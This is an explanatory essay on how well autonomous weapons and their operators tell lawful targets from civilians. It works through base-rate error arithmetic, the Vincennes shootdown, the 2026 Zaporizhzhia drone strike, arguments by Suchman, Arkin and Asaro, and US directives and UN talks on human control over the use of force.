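Classification errors are easier to count, but people often misread the count. Suppose one vehicle in 100 on a road is a military target, and a classifier correctly identifies 99 per cent of both targets and non-targets. Out of 10,000 vehicles, 100 are targets, and the software marks 99 of them. It also wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other 9,900, which is another 99, so half of the vehicles it marks are not targets.

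If *b* is the share of targets among all vehicles (the base rate), *s* the share of targets the software marks and *f* the share of non-targets it wrongly marks, the share of alarms that are correct is

*b* × *s* ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

The same classifier gives very different results in different places:

| Targets among all vehicles | False alarms among all alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 per cent |
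| 1 in 10 | 8 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 per cent |

A manufacturer could test the software on a range where half the vehicles are tanks and report that 99 per cent of its alarms were correct. If an army then used the same software in a city, where far fewer vehicles are tanks, most of the vehicles it marked might be taxis and vans. A human observer with the same error rates would do just as badly. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem, because nearly every aircraft over Iraq was friendly.

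For false alarms to make up only 1 per cent of all alarms on the road with one target in 100, the software could wrongly mark only about one non-target in 10,000 as a target. By the rule of three, a programme would need about 30,000 independent encounters with non-targets, with no false alarms, to support that rate.

An independent second check with the same error rates as the first would pass 98 of the 99 correct alarms and only one of the 99 false ones. But suppose a fifth of the false alarms come from something that misleads both checks, such as a farm trailer with a long pipe on top. The second check would then pass about 21 false alarms along with the 98 correct ones, so about one in six approved targets would be a false alarm. That error rate is far too high for a sergeant to fire whenever the two checks agree.

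### What armies and investigators have reported

Few published figures from 2025 and 2026 measure how well armed unmanned systems tell lawful targets from everything else. Most concern automatic terminal guidance, in which an operator picks a target and software steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. Those figures come from wartime use, not a controlled trial. They also measure hits, so a drone that accurately struck the wrong truck could count as a success.

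Ukraine's defence ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of 2026 and September, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. That could reflect greater use as much as greater accuracy. To pass the ministry's tests that month, a drone had to find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, lock on from 500 metres or more, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. This is a demanding test of tracking, but the published criteria include nothing about civilian vehicles, decoys or people surrendering.

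A drone flying at, say, 25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover those 500 metres. In that time, a crew can climb out of a vehicle, or a bus can pull up beside it. If jamming has cut the link, the operator can't call off the attack, and the software may be tracking only the object it has locked on to.

Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to find targets in images. In snow, Maven's rate could fall to about 30 per cent. Those figures are a poor guide to Maven's accuracy in 2026, since image recognition has improved quickly, but the effect of snow is still a good reason to ask for results by weather and terrain instead of one average.

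In the most serious recent case, software rather than an operator chose the target. On 6 July 2026, a small fixed-wing drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. None had a radio link to an operator. Russian operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, according to the Hindustan Times, which relied on a New York Times investigation. The software probably selected propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three of them.

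This account comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage, so one side in the war supplied most of the evidence. The physical evidence is still fairly strong. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and two contained an unencrypted minicomputer with terrain images and code specifying what to attack. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* likewise reports that operators directed the drone towards the petrol station and that it appears to have selected the specific target itself.

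On this account, the drone may have classified the propane tanks correctly, and the deaths are not evidence that it mistook people for tanks. It missed its target, and there is no sign in the account that its software checked whether people were nearby. Even perfect recognition of the tanks would not have fixed either problem.

### The USS Vincennes

People can also misidentify targets when their information is good. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both civilian and military aircraft used. The Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people aboard.

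Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His investigators compared what the crew had reported with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, displays and missile control.

| What the crew believed | What the system recorded |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter | It was transmitting a civilian code |
| It was descending towards the ship | It climbed steadily from take-off |
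| It was speeding up to attack | Its speed and course fitted a normal airline flight |

The mistake began when a crew member reported a military code from the aircraft. The inquiry thought his equipment had probably picked up a different aircraft near the airport. Others then treated the aircraft as an F-14, and later information didn't change their minds. An operator reported that it was descending when his own display showed it climbing. The crew took its failure to answer radio warnings as further evidence of hostile intent. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible fighter and deciding to fire.

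The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. Its psychological advisers used the term "scenario fulfillment" for the way people who expect an attack fit new information to that expectation. This explanation is plausible, but the recordings are much firmer evidence than any account of what the operators were thinking.

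The equipment also contributed to the mistake, because the correct data were aboard the ship but didn't reach the captain in a form he could use. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare altitude readings taken at different times on a small display. The inquiry recommended studying a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

The case therefore shows that a person with authority and accurate sensors can still lack the awareness needed to use them. It doesn't show that people are generally poor judges of targets, since the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it wasn't a threat. It also doesn't indicate how often crews correctly hold fire, because there is rarely an inquiry when an airliner passes safely.

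The case also does not show that a machine would have done better. Software would have avoided one of the errors if it had followed the recorded altitude, but it might also have marked the airliner as hostile if it had given weight to a military airfield, a course towards the ship and unanswered warnings.

### Lucy Suchman's argument

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people use technology, argued in a 2016 contribution to the United Nations (UN) talks on autonomous weapons that machines lack the awareness that discrimination requires. Her argument can be set out in five parts:

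1. The law requires an attacker to distinguish lawful targets from protected people and objects.
2. Doing so requires situational awareness, including an understanding of what people are doing and whether they pose a threat.
3. Nobody can specify that awareness in advance, because what matters depends on the situation as it develops.
4. A machine can act only on what its makers have specified in advance.
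5. Delegating the decision to a machine therefore breaks the law.

The third premise comes from Suchman's earlier work on how people follow instructions. Rules of engagement rely on a soldier's ability to recognise the situations they describe, but they do not supply that ability. For example, a soldier can follow the rule "do not fire on anyone who is surrendering" only if he or she can recognise surrender. A longer rule could list raised hands, white cloth and dropped weapons, but someone would still have to decide whether a man holding a white sheet is surrendering or carrying laundry.

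The fourth premise was easier to defend when programmers wrote most of a machine's behaviour by hand. A learned model can respond sensibly to scenes that nobody described to it. Suchman could reply that its makers still chose its data and labels, so it sorts new situations into old categories. That is true of a classifier whose only labels are "soldier" and "intruder", but less clearly true of large models that can describe an unfamiliar scene in words and reason about it. People also learn to recognise surrender from a limited number of examples, so the lack of a full specification doesn't prove that a machine can never recognise it adequately.

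The argument is stronger as a claim about evidence. If nobody can specify the awareness that distinction requires, engineers can't verify that a machine has it, and a commander would have to rely on test results from situations that may differ from the next one. A general claim that such a machine performs lawfully would then be very hard to support, though some uses of it could still be lawful.

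The second premise also counts against some human decisions. The sergeant who fires on the basis of video that is three seconds old may not know whether a man has just raised his hands. By Suchman's reasoning, his approval satisfies the law only if he has the awareness that the principle of distinction requires.

### Better than soldiers, or good enough for a desert

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He doesn't claim that they would be perfect. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he gave several reasons:

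- A machine need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is uncertain.
- Its sensors may be better than human senses, and it can combine information from more of them in the time available.
- It doesn't act from fear, anger or a wish for revenge.
- Designers could prevent it from fitting new information to an expected attack, as the Vincennes crew did.

Arkin also cited a 2006 survey in which about 10 per cent of US soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating non-combatants.

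His first reason is the most persuasive. A soldier who waits to see whether a farmer raises his rifle may be killed, while waiting with an unmanned vehicle risks only equipment. But remotely operated vehicles have this advantage too, so it is a reason to use unmanned systems in general and doesn't require software to make the decision. The advantage also disappears when the vehicle is protecting people who would die if it waited.

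The other reasons are weaker. The survey is evidence of deliberate misconduct, not of how often soldiers misidentify people. Fear and anger can lead to crimes, but pity can make a soldier hold fire. Removing emotion also doesn't remove fixed expectations, since software can learn biases from its training data.

Researchers could test Arkin's claim by showing soldiers and software the same scenes, with a mix of farmers, fighters and people surrendering, and counting the wrongful shots. The Maven comparison covered only tank recognition, which is an earlier and easier step. Until someone publishes a test of the fourth step in realistic conditions, Arkin's argument supports research but doesn't justify giving a machine the decision.

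A second reply is that some settings need much less awareness. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that autonomous weapons could be lawful in places with few or no civilians, such as a remote desert or the high seas away from shipping routes. The base-rate calculation supports them. Where half the vehicles are tanks, one in 100 of the 99 per cent classifier's alarms is false, compared with 50 in 100 on the busier road.

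But the commander still has to know before launch that the desert is empty of civilians and will stay empty, and that knowledge becomes outdated as refugees, herders or aid convoys move. Soldiers can also surrender even where there are no civilians. A weapon that attacks incoming missiles avoids the problem of surrender, which partly explains why many critics of autonomous weapons object less to such defences. Tanks are a harder case because their crews can surrender.

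### When accuracy is beside the point

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to a machine that never misidentified anyone. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a decision to kill requires human judgement, and that people have a duty not to delegate it. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised a related objection about human dignity. On this view, a person is entitled to have another human consider whether to kill him, and a machine that compares his shape with a profile doesn't give him that consideration.

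Artillery is a difficulty for this argument because a gun crew may never see the people its shells kill and can't consider them one by one. Asaro could answer that people still choose the place and the moment and can cancel the next shell. That answer has some force, but it also applies to a commander who launches an autonomous weapon at a particular column of tanks. The argument therefore works best against weapons that search for people over a wide area or a long time.

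If Arkin is right and software would kill, say, half as many civilians as soldiers do, keeping the decision human would mean accepting the additional deaths. Asaro could accept this, as many people accept that a court should hear a defendant even if an algorithm would make fewer mistakes. Accuracy tests cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about what people owe one another.

The principle still requires designers to give the operator enough information and time to refuse. If a person matters because he considers whether to kill, a sergeant who approves every target boxed on his screen contributes very little. Former soldiers who know how badly people can err may still want a person to decide. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement while describing a long firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009.

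### Directive 3000.09 and its unfinished revision

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. The latest published text dates from January 2023. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

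The Department of Defense's 2023 text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also have performed adequately in realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate them must act with appropriate care and within the law of war. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually.

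Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had never made clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 text replaced "shall" with "will", although a Pentagon official attributed the change to house style. The first criticism matters more to an engineer, because a requirement for appropriate judgement can't be tested until somebody adds specific criteria, such as that the operator know the target's location to within ten metres.

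The US government defended this flexibility in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. It argued that the appropriate level of human judgement about force differs between weapons, settings and functions, and that exercising this judgement doesn't always require manual control of the weapon. This is reasonable for a ship under attack, where missiles could sink it while a sailor was approving each shot. But the flexibility would also let a programme describe almost any arrangement as appropriate if the senior reviewers agreed.

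The text may already be out of date. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by late November, though the deadline was 3 September. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. It doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force, so it's unclear whether the update will keep that phrase.

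Congress may keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in force by writing it into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would do this and also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility". A person can be responsible for an attack without knowing what the weapon will hit, so the second requirement would add accountability more than awareness.

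Military doctrine may be moving in the other direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but didn't release. The principles describe an expected change from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice, so this doesn't contradict what the principles say about future systems.

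CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would cover a case that a definition centred on the final weapon can miss, in which software narrows 10,000 vehicles to one and a sergeant then fires. The sergeant has selected the target only in a limited sense, because he knows nothing about the other 9,999.

### Predefined targets and approvals that expire

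The Department of Defense recommended in its 2021 safety guide that autonomous functions select and engage only targets that "have been predefined by an authorized human". Another precept in the guide calls for designs that minimise the chance of firing on a friendly or unintended target group. The first precept seems to keep discrimination with a person, but "predefined" could mean that the person chose a particular tank he had seen at a crossroads, or that he chose a category such as "tanks in this valley".

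In the first case, a person identifies the target and the software only has to find it again. In the second, the software completes the first three steps for every vehicle it encounters, and anyone who judged lawfulness did so before knowing which vehicle would be the target. The Zaporizhzhia drone might have met the looser reading, since somebody had chosen propane tanks as a category of target and sent it towards a place that had some. A programme meant to follow the stricter reading should require a person to approve each individual object.

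Even an approval for one object becomes outdated, which is why the Department of Defense wants approvals to expire. To choose the time, engineers can look at how quickly the facts could change. Suppose civilians enter a sector at random, on average once every four hours. The chance that someone has entered *t* minutes after the last check is

1 − *e*^(−*t*/240).

After 30 minutes it is about 12 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent, the approval would have to expire after 2.4 minutes. That limit might suit a drone flight but not a two-hour patrol, because a person would have to keep rechecking the sector.

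Averages also miss the most dangerous changes. Civilians may stay indoors for hours and then all leave during a pause in the shelling, and a soldier can surrender within a second of being approved as a target. An expiry time limits how old a judgement can be, but it doesn't replace the ability to cancel an attack when something changes. This is one reason a lost radio link matters so much for a weapon already in flight.

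### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention, the Hindustan Times reports. Under this definition, the user doesn't choose or even know the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike. According to Outlook India, the weapon detects characteristics such as heat, shape or speed and compares them with a stored target profile.

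After the November 2026 conference, the ICRC repeated its call for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). In 2021 it had proposed limiting these other weapons by type of target, area, duration and scale, keeping them away from civilians, and ensuring that a person could supervise them and intervene in time. If targeting people were banned, machines would no longer have to identify surrendering soldiers or armed civilians, but they would still have to identify disabled tanks with crews inside.

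States have debated such proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single country can block them.

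The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. It did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty, although the UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026 and 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

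Little changes immediately for engineers. A News notes that existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. States disagree about specific prohibitions and limits, and a programme that starts now could field its weapon before they agree on any.

### How much awareness each standard demands

Supporters of new rules often use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but in Article 36's version the technology must be predictable, the user must have accurate information about the weapon and the context, and people must be able to intervene in time and answer for the result.

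| What a person must know | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Meaningful human control" |
|---|---|---|
| How the weapon behaves | Enough to operate it with appropriate care | Enough to foresee its effects |
| The setting | Enough for the decision to use force, as reviewers judge | Who and what is there, for as long as the weapon is active |
| The particular target | Not necessarily | Disputed; some supporters want a person to approve each one |
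| Events after launch | Depends on the weapon | Enough to intervene in time |

The American phrase allows people to gain more of their awareness before the attack. A commander could study the valley at noon, approve the category "tanks" and have no newer information at two o'clock. Supporters of meaningful human control would probably object unless someone kept watching the valley and could stop the attack. They would also reject the sergeant's veto, because his video is too old for him to intervene in time.

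The two phrases can lead to the same design. A missile defence system that a ship's crew activates during an attack, watches and can switch off might satisfy both. The phrases differ most for weapons that search for a target after losing the link to their operators, since nobody can then know what the weapons have found.

Neither phrase specifies how old the sergeant's information may be. A programme would have to write its own requirement for the patrol vehicle. For example, the gun might have to stay on safe before each burst until the sergeant can see the figure on video less than one second old, has stated what the figure is doing that makes him a lawful target, and has confirmed that nobody else is in the line of fire.
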